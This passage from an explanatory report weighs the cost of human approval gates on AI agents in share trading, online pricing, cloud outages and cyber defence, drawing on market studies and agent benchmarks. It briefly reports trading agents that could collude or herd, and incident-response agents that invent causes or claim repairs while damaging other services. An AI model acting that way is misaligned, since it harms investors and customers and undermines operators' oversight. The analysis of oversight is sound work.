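Latency arbitrage meets the condition about rank, since the second message to arrive earns nothing. It also meets the condition about delay, since even the 97 milliseconds of 2005 were too short for a person to approve a trade. The gate in the game therefore has to stand for something else here, such as the time a firm spends testing its software or the checks its system runs before each order. Budish and colleagues make this connection in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. They write that if exchanges processed orders in batches, there would be "no incentive to trade off code robustness for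 speed", which implies that the incentive exists now.

The condition about accident costs is less clear for trading. A firm pays for its own bad trades immediately and in full, so it has a strong reason to be careful. Hall said in 2024 that trading firms shared many of his worries for the sake of their own performance and were "rightly cautious". As he understood it, they used deep learning to find new trading signals, then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. We would expect this caution from the version of the game with a $45 million accident cost, but that version doesn't cover the losses a firm causes to others in a falling market.

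Online pricing fits less well. A shop that cuts its price first gains sales only until its rivals match it, and some customers will stay with a shop they know. The effect of an approval delay depends on how fast rivals move, and economists who tracked online retailers found some that could reprice hourly and others only weekly. Suppose two shops' supplier cuts its prices, and one shop needs ten minutes to approve a lower price of its own. If its rival lowers its price six hours after the supplier does, the wait uses up about 3% of the shop's head start. If the rival takes 15 minutes, the wait uses up two thirds. An approval step that made little difference can therefore start to matter because a rival got faster, even if nothing changed inside the shop.

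A shop bears most of the cost of its own pricing mistakes. If an agent lists a $500 television at $50 and 200 people buy one before anybody notices, the shop loses $90,000 and its customers lose nothing. Competition therefore gives the shop less reason to be reckless than it gives a firm that can pass the damage on. The race to change prices faster also has some value, because customers benefit when prices come down sooner. It's harder to find anybody outside the trading firms who benefits when those firms cut the last few milliseconds from their trading times.

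Approval clearly takes long enough to matter in cloud outages, since it accounted for 12 of the 20 minutes in the checkout example. But the value of saving those minutes depends little on how fast rivals are, because customers can't move their systems to another provider during a 20-minute outage. For a single outage, a provider therefore faces nearly the same choice as it would without rivals.

Rivalry comes in later, when customers renew contracts and compare providers' records. Even then, a few minutes may not count. A promise of 99.9% availability over a 30-day month allows about 43 minutes of downtime. One outage stays within that limit whether it lasts eight minutes without the approval gate or 20 minutes with it. Three such outages total 24 minutes without the gate, but 60 with it, which breaks the promise. Competition through contracts therefore penalizes delay when it pushes total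 downtime past the limit. This pressure is greatest on providers whose services fail often, who also have the most reason to want a second opinion on a repair.

Cloud providers usually compensate customers for an outage with credits against the bill, which can be far less than what the customers lost. This limits what a provider owes whether an agent makes a wrong repair or a repair takes too long. It therefore weakens both the reason to require approval before an agent acts and the reason to drop that requirement. It is impossible to tell which effect is larger without figures for both.

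Fear of accidents might restrain a competing firm, but an intruder who lets software attack without supervision has little reason to worry about breaking the victim's systems. A security team therefore can't expect mutual restraint, and has to decide how much unsupervised defence is worth having against an attacker who is already fast.

### When fast agents sell together

The largest cost a trading firm can impose on others is probably its part in a general fall in prices. Suppose prices drop by 1%, and each drop prompts agents to sell, which causes another drop 90% as large. If nothing interrupts them, the drops of 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on add up to about 10%. Suppose also that the buyers who would stop the fall need five minutes to assess it and find the money. If each round of selling takes a minute, prices have fallen about 4.7% by the time the buyers arrive, but if each round takes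 a second, prices have fallen almost the full 10%.

The agents' similarity matters as much as their speed, because speed does the most damage when many agents would make the same decision. If they differ enough that some buy while others sell, each round might be only half as large as the last. The total fall is then about 2%, and it hardly matters whether a round takes a minute or a second.

Hall expects trading systems to become more alike, though he says this isn't guaranteed. He suggests that today's markets are varied partly because each human trader can take in only some of the information. Once firms agree on the best design for a trading system and can feed it nearly all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to use a different one. As more money follows one strategy, firms also need to borrow more to keep up their returns, which makes them more sensitive to a sudden change.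 He compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after other funds and banks had adopted similar methods.

His speech also describes agents that trade on how they expect others to behave instead of on what an asset is worth. If such an agent predicts more selling, it sells an asset that is already cheap and pushes the price further below its fair value. The trade can be profitable for the agent's owner, so an approver who judged it by the firm's own profit would let it through. An approval gate inside the firm could therefore prevent this harm only by slowing everything down.

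*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives a reason to distrust the agents' judgement in a financial crisis. Crises are rare and each one is different, so a system that learns from past data has little to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) explains why institutions race each other in a crisis. A bank or fund facing a shock can stay in the market or run, and if others are about to run, it does best to go first, because the earliest sellers get the best prices. AI lets each institution decide sooner, so a crisis that used to build up over days could happen in hours or minutes.

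They don't think the effect always goes this way. When a shock is small enough for institutions to survive by staying in the market, capable AI may detect that prices have fallen too far and buy, steadying the market. AI would then make small disturbances milder and large ones worse. That would make safety hard to judge from experience, because a long run of calm years would look like evidence that the agents were stabilising the market.

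In *AI Trading Risks "Swift and Vicious" Crises*, Moore reports a warning from Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, that such crises could outpace central banks that lack the latest technology. The people deciding whether to lend to a failing bank would be like the on-call engineer who wakes up after the event, except that they can't easily give an agent standing permission to spend public money.

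It is uncertain how close any of this is, but the Bank of England has become more worried. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In its 2026 response to the Treasury Committee's inquiry on AI in financial services, the Bank said risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. The Bank has also begun to simulate herding, in which many agents trade the same way at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

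Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price. Collusion does not fit easily with the idea of a race, because agents that learned not to undercut one another would compete less, and their owners would gain at investors' expense. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

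None of these warnings measures how much AI agents have deepened a sell-off. Hall presented his 2024 argument as a thought experiment about systems that firms might build in the future. The best-supported part is the incentive to be first, which the price records show directly. The claim that agents from different firms will respond alike is a forecast.

Requiring a person to approve every trade is an unlikely remedy. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that regulators could rely on a human in the loop for every action, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Hall proposed limits inside the trading system, human oversight from outside it, and a kill switch, which would leave people at most on the loop,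 supervising the system without approving each trade.

### Two replies

Romero notes that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid. This is compatible with the model, in which the same firms both make markets, which investors need, and trade against each other's outdated prices, which costs investors money. Replacing a slow human market maker with a computer may well lower the cost of trading, even if later spending on ever faster connections does nothing for investors. Evidence that automation helped therefore doesn't show whether further increases in speed will.

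Speed can also affect liquidity differently in a crisis than on an average day. It helps keep spreads narrow in calm conditions, but it also lets market makers protect themselves by cancelling their prices quickly. Investors can trade with another firm when only one cancels, but when every market maker cancels within the same few milliseconds, investors who need to sell find few buyers.

The other reply is that firms compete on reliability as well as speed. Suppose, in the two-firm game, that customers who see a firm's accidents move $30 million of business a year to its rival. If only one firm removes its gate, it gets 90 − 15 − 30 = $45 million, less than the $50 million it had. If its rival has already removed its gate, a firm that keeps its own gets 10 + 30 = $40 million, more than the $35 million it would get by following. Keeping the gate is again the dominant strategy, without a regulator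 or a change in liability.

This seems a serious reason to doubt that every business will race to remove oversight. It should be strongest where customers sign long contracts and read incident reports, as large cloud customers do. But it depends on customers being able to tell careful providers from careless ones. If serious mistakes are rare, a careless provider can go for years with a clean record, and customers will have as little evidence about its agents as the shop did about its own. Competition on reliability also rewards quick repair, because customers notice long outages most easily. They see the extra 12 minutes every time a provider waits for approval, but they rarely hear when an approver stops a wrong repair.

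## Measured value of speed in trading, pricing, outages and cyberattacks

The case for removing an approval gate depends on what a delay costs, but the cost per minute (c in the approval-gate rule) has so far been an invented number. Economists have measured the value of speed closely in share trading and fairly well in online retail. Most outage figures are managers' estimates. For cyberattacks, losses are better documented than the time a defender has to prevent them.

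### Races for out-of-date share prices

An exchange's usual records list the orders, trades and cancellations that took effect. They leave out failed attempts, so a researcher who sees a trade can't tell whether one firm tried to make it or ten did. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead studied the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which also identify the firms that acted too late. The exchange replies that an order has expired if a firm tries to buy at a price that has just gone, and that a cancellation has failed if a firm tries to withdraw its own price too late.

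The UK's financial regulator, where two of the three researchers worked, obtained the 2.2 billion messages from the exchange. They covered 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. A single clock, accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second), timestamped each message as it reached the edge of the exchange's network.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond to the result, so two messages 100 microseconds apart were almost certainly responses to the same earlier news.

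The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds, though the median lead was 46. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost because of small random delays inside the exchange.

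An average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth were unprofitable a second later. But there were about 71,000 races a day across all the shares, worth £132,000 in total. Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for more than 80% of the losses. If the races they won were of average value, the six firms made an average of about £18,000 each per day, or some £4.5 million a year, from this one exchange, before paying for their speed.

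Much of this money came from slower firms. The six fastest firms did about 80% of the buying and selling at out-of-date prices but had posted only 42% of those prices. Slower firms tried to cancel their out-of-date prices in time in only about 8% of races, compared with 35% for the six fastest. The basic arms-race model assumes that equally fast firms take turns winning, but many of the firms posting prices in London barely competed on speed.

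Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost the market 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 if trades made during races are left out. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so this is about 50p on a £10,000 trade. That is too little to matter to households saving for retirement, but a fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay about £500,000. They also estimate that exchange rules preventing these races would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately.

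Their estimate for all British share trading is about £60 million a year. Applying the London rate to trading volumes worldwide gives $4.8 billion for 2018, often quoted as $5 billion. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, mainly depending on how late a losing message can arrive and still count as part of the race. The calculation assumes that other countries' exchanges resemble London's, which is doubtful for the United States, where 16 exchanges trade the same shares. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races probably happen. Budish helped to write the model behind the study and favours the reform that its results support, but the paper shows how much the answer changes under other definitions of a race. An estimate of billions of dollars a year seems fair, but the exact figure is unreliable.

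None of this gives a cost per minute, because a firm loses the same £2 whether it is a fraction of a millisecond or an hour late.

The programs in these races were conventional trading algorithms, and today's language-model agents would be far too slow to compete. The London results show how strong the incentive to be fast is, but they aren't evidence that firms have handed trading to agents. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. An agent that looks for new trading signals overnight could be valuable without placing an order, and a person has time to check what it finds.

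### Online retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens over about a year and a half. They identify the retailers only as A to E in their results. A and B could change a price at any hour. C changed prices once a day, early in the morning, and D and E changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

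The faster retailers charged less. For identical products, B charged about 7% more than A, C about 10% more, D 28% more and E 33% more. Speed may not fully explain the gap, since some retailers' customers may care less about price. Brown and MacKay tested one other explanation, delivery costs, by comparing different quantities of a drug sold in identical packaging, and found that these costs explained little of the gap.

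The fast retailers also seemed to watch the slow ones' prices. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. Neither increase appeared before D's change, which suggests that A and B were reacting to D rather than to an event that affected all three.

It would be natural to expect faster reactions to drive prices down. In the researchers' model, they push prices up. Take two shops with similar products that cost nothing to supply, where each shop sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price), in arbitrary units. The results depend on whether one shop can update more often than the other:

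| | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both update at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One updates twice as often | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One reacts at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |

In the last row, the faster shop's best price is always halfway between 1 and whatever the slower shop charges. If the slower shop cut its price from 1.50 to 1.30 and its rival stayed at 1.25, the slower shop's profit would rise from 1.125 to 1.235. But the rival immediately drops to 1.15, so the slower shop's profit falls to 1.105. The slower shop does better by leaving its price high and letting the faster shop undercut it. MacKay and Brown explained this in a letter to Britain's competition authority, writing that slower firms may "give up" on price competition without any collusion.

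The faster shop gains a lot and the slower one gains a little, so the slower shop has a reason to stay slow. If it caught up, both would go back to a profit of 1. The incentives are very different in the game between two firms with approval gates, where the firm that kept its gate lost most of its business.

That last result assumes the shops are free to choose a new price each time. If both instead commit to formulas that follow each other's prices, prices can stay high even though both shops are fast. In the same example, each shop could set its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both would then charge 1.50 and earn 1.50, and neither could do better by changing its formula.

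Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of the model to the five retailers. They estimated that differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2%, A's profit by 22% and the profits of the two slowest retailers by about 4%, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. Across all the personal-care products these retailers sell online, the same effect would cost customers about $300 million a year. I would treat these figures as rough, because the researchers estimated market shares from Google searches and assumed that all five retailers had the same costs.

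Waiting 12 minutes for human approval would barely slow these retailers down, because the extra price changes at A and B built up over two to three days. The number of changes is a bigger obstacle. A made about 236 price changes a day on allergy drugs alone. At a minute each, one person would spend nearly four hours a day approving them, and large retailers sell thousands of other products. People can realistically approve the pricing formula and check unusual results, but they can't approve every price.

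Checking unusual results matters because pricing formulas can react badly to each other. Brown and MacKay mention a book whose price reached nearly $24 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would reach $24 million in about 55 rounds. Somebody would have nearly eight weeks to notice if the sellers updated daily, but little more than two days if they updated hourly.

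### What a minute of downtime costs

Companies that sell monitoring or recovery products often publish figures for the cost of downtime. *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime*, from the monitoring software company Splunk, reports a 2026 survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies. It puts the cost at $300 million a year per company, or over $900,000 per hour of downtime. That is about $15,000 a minute, three times the figure for the hypothetical online shop.

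Dividing $300 million a year by $900,000 an hour gives about 333 hours of downtime a year, or nearly an hour a day. Large companies aren't completely down for that long, so the total presumably includes faults in many separate systems, some of them minor. A manager who used $15,000 a minute as the cost of one system's failure could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* is more useful because operators reported the cost of a particular incident. Uptime sells assessments of data centres' resilience, so it also benefits if outages look expensive, but it publishes its sample sizes. Of 77 operators with a significant outage in the past three years, 29% put the total cost of their most damaging one below $100,000, 52% put it between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% put it higher. The share at $100,000 or more rose from 57% in 2025 to 71%,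 although some of that rise could be chance with so few respondents.

These are totals per incident, and Uptime doesn't say how long the outages lasted. Trying two plausible durations gives a rough cost per minute. The last column applies the approval-gate rule, with 4% of the agent's actions wrong and an approver who catches half of those:

| Total cost | Assumed duration | Average cost per minute | Cost of a 12-minute wait | Damage per wrong action at which the gate breaks even |
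|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 12 hours | $139 | $1,700 | $83,000 |
| $100,000 | 4 hours | $417 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| $1 million | 12 hours | $1,389 | $16,700 | $830,000 |
| $1 million | 4 hours | $4,167 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |

About four in five of these operators estimated that their worst outage cost $1 million or less. If it lasted more than 200 minutes, each minute cost them less than the $5,000 in the shop example, and often far less. At that lower cost, approval would be worth keeping even where a wrong action does fairly modest damage. The averages probably also overstate the value of saving a minute, because the totals include repairs and damage to reputation, some of which the operator would suffer however quickly service returned. But a minute at the busiest time of the year can cost much more than the average.

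Many of these outages also had causes that an agent can't fix by acting sooner. For 56% of operators in the survey, power problems were the main cause of their most damaging incident. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, another Uptime publication (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), reports that a maintenance mistake in late 2025 led to a cooling failure that stopped trading at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, for 11 hours.

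Approval time matters more for software faults. In a separate Uptime survey, 74 respondents who had experienced major software or IT-system outages named the most common causes. About half chose faulty software or firmware, and about half chose configuration or change-management mistakes. A rollback can often fix either kind of problem.

Donnellan and colleagues also track outages that reach the news or social media, 55% of which ended within 12 hours. In a 12-hour outage, removing a 12-minute wait shortens the disruption by 1.7%. Uptime rates the accuracy of such public reports as poor, and they mostly cover big failures. Engineers fix many smaller outages before journalists notice them, and a wait for approval can take up a much larger share of a short outage, as it did in the 20-minute checkout failure.

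### Attackers set their own deadline

Some of the largest losses in Uptime's list for 2025 came from ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment to unlock them. An attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped its online sales for 46 days and cost it an estimated £300 million in sales. Another forced the carmaker Jaguar to shut down manufacturing and dealership systems for five weeks, with losses estimated at £1.9 billion.

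Marks & Spencer's £300 million loss averages about £4,500 a minute over 46 days. A 12-minute wait for approval during the recovery would have cost about £54,000, or 0.02% of the total. But the same wait before the attackers encrypted the company's systems could have cost the full £300 million, if it had kept the company from stopping them in time.

As in the earlier example of the stolen customer records, the value of speed depends mostly on the chance that a delay lets the attack succeed. If a 12-minute wait carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £300 million loss, it costs £300,000 on average. With the same error and catch rates as before, the gate is worth keeping only if a wrong defensive action would do more than £15 million of damage. If the chance is one in ten, the wait costs £30 million on average, and the damage from a wrong action would have to exceed £1.5 billion. To choose between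 these cases, a security team would need to know how long the intruders were inside each company before the damage began, which Donnellan and colleagues don't say.

Even an organisation without competitors faces this pressure. A trading firm can decline to join a race and lose only the profit from it, but a hospital can't opt out of being attacked. If intruders learn to work twice as fast, the hospital has half as long to respond, whatever other hospitals do.

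When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes, so users need to install the patch before attackers exploit that flaw. Breeden warns of this and says that AI is uncovering many more flaws that need patches. She also says that openly available AI models may trail the most advanced ones by only four to eight months, so attackers may soon have similar tools. As a central banker, she has reason to emphasise threats to the financial system, but she isn't selling a defence against them. Her speech doesn't include a typical time between a patch's release and the first attack.

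Installing every patch immediately is also risky. Breeden cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted its customers' systems in 2024. A bank could weigh the two risks with the approval-gate rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day without a patch brings a 0.5% chance of a $50 million break-in, so a day's delay costs $250,000 on average. Suppose also that 1% of patches would cause $10 million of disruption and that testing catches 80% of those, which saves an average of $80,000 per patch. A full day of testing would then cost more than it saves. Six hours would cost only $62,500, which is worthwhile if the shorter test catches as many faults, and would still leave time for a person to review the results.

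### How much time a person has

Twelve minutes means something very different in each of these settings:

| Activity | Measured time | A 12-minute wait in comparison | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for an out-of-date share price | Median of 46 microseconds between winner and first loser | About 16 million times as long | Which program to run and within what limits |
| Response to a rival's online price | Two to three days | Less than 0.5% | The formula, and any unusual price |
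| Large public outage | 12 hours or less in 55% of cases | 1.7% of 12 hours | Most individual repairs |
| Recovery of Marks & Spencer's online sales | 46 days | 0.02% | Almost every step |

In trading, a person is too slow even to notice the opportunity. In the other three rows, a person usually has time to make any one decision, and the difficulty is the number of decisions. A retailer with hundreds of price changes a day can run out of reviewers even though none of the changes is urgent. An outage usually requires far fewer decisions, so an operator can keep someone on duty to make them.

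Stopping an intruder doesn't fit in the table, because the time available depends on what the intruder does next. The security team may have a week or a few minutes, and often can't tell which until the attack is over.

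## Controlled tests of agents in incident response and simulated markets

The approval-gate rule depends on the cost of delay, the agent's error rate (p), the approver's catch rate (v) and the damage a mistake does (D). Published tests mostly measure the error rate, usually on a copy of a service that no customers use.

### Few researchers let their agents act

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found little evidence about agents that act. Fourteen systems only give advice (L1), and six investigate by themselves but change nothing (L2). Two, Nissist and STRATUS, can change a running service without asking (L4). None is at L3, where a person approves each action. The audit therefore does not compare the same agent with and without an approval gate, the comparison an operator would most want when deciding whether to remove the gate.

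The audit also grades the strongest test behind each system:

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Ran the system on prepared data or on faults they injected | How accurate it is compared with other systems |
| E2 | Replayed past incidents from a real service | The same, with a realistic mix of incidents but the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Put it into real use, let it follow live incidents, or ran a user study | That people use it, but not that results improved |
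| E4 | Compared recovery and side effects in a live service | Whether it improved results |

Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Nissist is one of them, based on a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS has only E1 evidence, and neither system has reached E4. Zhao and colleagues point out that there is less evidence for agents with more authority, because testing an agent that acts on a live service exposes the service to the errors researchers want to measure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, finds that the evidence for letting agents undo their actions comes mainly from code repositories and test beds.

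### How much time agents save

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes one of the few trials in a working service. A team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services used an agent on 232 tickets over 17 weeks. For each ticket, the agent searched the team's runbook (written repair instructions), logs and old tickets, then posted a diagnosis and suggested steps. Its first comment typically appeared within 36 seconds and cost about one cent. The engineers made every decision and carried out every repair.

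The paper concludes that the team resolved incidents faster, but its figures only weakly support this. In the first phase, the average time to close an automatic alarm fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 days in the eighth. But the third week was the slowest of that phase, and the first week's average was only 2.7 days. The average across all alarms was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. For customers' tickets, it rose from 7.8 days to 9.6. There was no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell what would have happened without the agent.

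These tickets were also a poor test of speed, because an agent that replaced a full hour of investigation would have shortened a 4.2-day ticket by only 1%. D'Antonio and Xie write that they would have liked to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system didn't record it.

Agents can also be slow. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that plans how to recover from a cyberattack. It reads the security logs, guesses the attacker's tactics and proposes three possible actions. It then simulates the recovery after each one and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. If the next alerts don't match its prediction, it revises its guess about the attacker.

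The paper reports recovery up to 23% faster than with three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. It measures recovery time in actions, not minutes, so disconnecting a server, which takes seconds, counts the same as a half-hour scan. Each action counts as one unit, or two if another model, GPT-5.2, classifies it as superfluous, and a plan that never reaches recovery counts as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its guesses, so it was evaluating plans it had partly shaped.

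The agent took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions on a single graphics processor. The intruder in the earlier example, who needs ten minutes to copy customer records, would finish before the plan was ready. An operator who removed a 12-minute approval step but added 20 minutes of planning would end up eight minutes slower. More processors could shorten the wait by running the simulations in parallel.

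*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports 348 trials of a single incident, in which a login service starts failing after a new release. In a third of the trials, a small language model received one prompt asking for a diagnosis, a remedy and a risk assessment. In another third, the same model answered three separate prompts in sequence. The two arrangements took almost the same time, 41.6 and 40.3 seconds. The remaining third represented a person reading dashboards, which took about 120 seconds, but Drammeh generated those times from estimates rather than measuring them.

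Drammeh concludes that splitting the task improves quality and consistency, not speed. The three-prompt version scored 0.69 for quality in every trial, compared with an average of 0.40 for the single prompt. The scoring program rewarded answers that contained version numbers or shared words with the known solution, which was to return to version 2.3.0. In the prompts printed in the paper, only the three-prompt version mentions 2.3.0 as the previous stable release. Some of the quality gain may therefore come from including part of the answer in the prompts.

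The single-prompt average of 42 seconds also leaves out one run that hung for 67 minutes, which would raise the average to 76 seconds. The exclusion is reasonable when comparing typical speeds, but an operator whose service is down needs to know how often the agent hangs and what takes over when it does.

### How often agents are wrong

Early agents rarely found the cause of a failure. The 2025 paper that introduced OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of monitoring data, reported that the best agent solved 38 of them (11.34%). Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is now a historical baseline.

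The newer OpenRCA 2.0 has 500 cases and scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that 76.0% of answers named a correct service, but only 61.5% also traced a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% found the complete set of causes. The two benchmarks use different cases and scoring, so the rise from 11% to 76% doesn't measure progress. Naming the right service may be enough for a rollback, but if a failure has two causes, an agent that finds only one may fix it and close the incident while the other remains.

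ORCA-bench tests coding agents on 1,079 on-call tasks in a running test system. Agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, and access to the source code changed every measure of performance. Other studies in the survey also suggest that much of an agent's advantage comes from gathering more evidence rather than reasoning better about the same evidence. In one comparison, an agent that followed written operating procedures located 64% of faults, compared with 35.5% for an agent without them. An operator could therefore lower p by giving the agent better data and instructions, without waiting for a better model.

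Some researchers run the repairs that models propose, because a wrong diagnosis isn't the same as a harmful action. In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that starts a working service and injects one of seven kinds of fault. It gives the model the name of the failed component and the type of failure, runs the repair script the model writes, and checks whether the fault is gone. Their specially trained model was up to 49% more accurate, on average, than nine general language models.

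The check covers only the injected fault. If the fault overloads service A's processor, the benchmark measures only that processor, so a script that fixed the overload by starving service B of resources would count as a success. The benchmark can therefore show whether a repair worked, but it provides little evidence about D.

The measures that help an agent succeed can differ from those that limit the damage it does. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure computer networks, better tools made the agents succeed more often but didn't change how often they damaged other users' networks. Isolating the networks from each other limited the damage, whichever tools the agents had.

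### Undoing a mistake, or choosing from a short list

STRATUS is designed to reduce D by making its agents' changes reversible. Some of its agents can only read data, and a separate repair agent makes changes and can roll them back. The goal, called transactional non-regression, is that a failed repair never leaves the service worse off than before.

This guarantee holds only if one party changes the system at a time, undoing an action restores the earlier state, and the risk of each action stays within a limit. The first condition would be hard to meet in a serious outage, when several engineers may be changing settings at once. If one of them edits a setting after the agent does, the agent's undo could erase that edit. The second condition fails for anything that has left the system, such as a payment or an email to customers. Even a perfect undo doesn't recover the time lost to a wrong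 repair.

Narya, which predates agents built on language models, has much stronger evidence, the only E4 evidence in the survey. It predicts failures in a cloud provider's machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions to protect the virtual machines (software-based computers) that customers rent on them. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and measured results over fifteen months.

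This evidence was possible because Narya's job is narrow. A large cloud has enough machine failures to compare policies, and software can automatically measure whether an action helped. An online shop with ten serious incidents a year, each different, can't run such a comparison. Narya's record supports letting software act alone when the task is frequent and the actions are few and well understood, but it provides little evidence about an agent that investigates an unfamiliar outage and decides what to change.

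### A system that can decline to act

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, treat the choice to act as part of the problem. Their system can carry out a repair, wait for more evidence, hand the incident to a person, or deliberately do nothing. It tries to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ε

E is the expected value, and the sums run over the successive decisions in an incident. The reward r is 1 for a successful repair, 0 for a partial repair or a handover to a person, and negative for a false repair, meaning one that fails or makes things worse. The term c is 1 for each false repair and 0 otherwise. The factor γ gives later decisions less weight. The operator chooses the limit ε, which was 0.10 in the experiments.

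Before acting, the system estimates three risks for each possible repair: how far its effects could spread, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how much five separate predictors disagree about the outcome. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit for any one of these risks. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of working, but the restart scores 0.70 for spread and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

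The system then ranks the remaining repairs, partly by what happened in similar past incidents, and carries out the best one only if that looks more useful than calling a person. The test used Train Ticket, a practice booking service made of 41 small programs, and 1,664 injected faults of 11 types. The last column below is calculated from the reported figures. It assumes that the false-repair rate covers all decisions, as the paper's definition implies, and that the system acted whenever it didn't call a person.

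| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs, share of all decisions | Handed to a person | False repairs, share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
| New method with a fixed threshold for calling a person | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Full new method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

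The full method reduced false repairs by 39% compared with the runbook, but its rate of 11.2% still exceeded its own limit of 10%. Dai and colleagues call the limit a hard operational requirement, though they acknowledge that their method doesn't formally guarantee staying within it.

The last column suggests that most of the improvement over the runbook came from acting less often. When the system acted, it was wrong about as often as the runbook. Choosing which incidents to hand over still helped, since the full method called a person less often than the fixed-threshold version and made fewer false repairs. The resolved incidents include those a person fixed, and the operator decisions in the training data were simulated.

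The language model with no risk check, which acted every time, took 22% longer to restore service than the full method and 12% longer than the runbook. These figures include the time added by rolling back failed repairs. An agent that skips a check can therefore lose the time it saved, although the comparison with handing an incident to an engineer depends on how quickly a real engineer would respond.

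These error rates are much higher than the 4% in the shop example. If the shop's error rate were 18% and its other numbers stayed the same, the gate would pay for itself once a wrong action did about $670,000 of damage, instead of $3 million. But many false repairs in this test may simply have failed to help, so the average damage could be small. An operator would need to separate harmless failures from harmful ones before using the figure.

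The system is more likely to act alone when on-call engineers are busy, which makes sense if requests would otherwise queue for an hour. This also carries risk, because engineers are likely to be busiest during a large, confusing outage, when a wrong action can do the most harm. The system also takes into account an incident's severity and importance, which can lead it to call a person instead.

### Agents in simulated markets

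*Project Logos* (2026) is an attempt by central banks to study what happens when many firms' agents trade together, which a test of one agent can't show. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market alongside managers that follow fixed rules, so researchers can compare how each kind interprets information, moves money and responds to limits.

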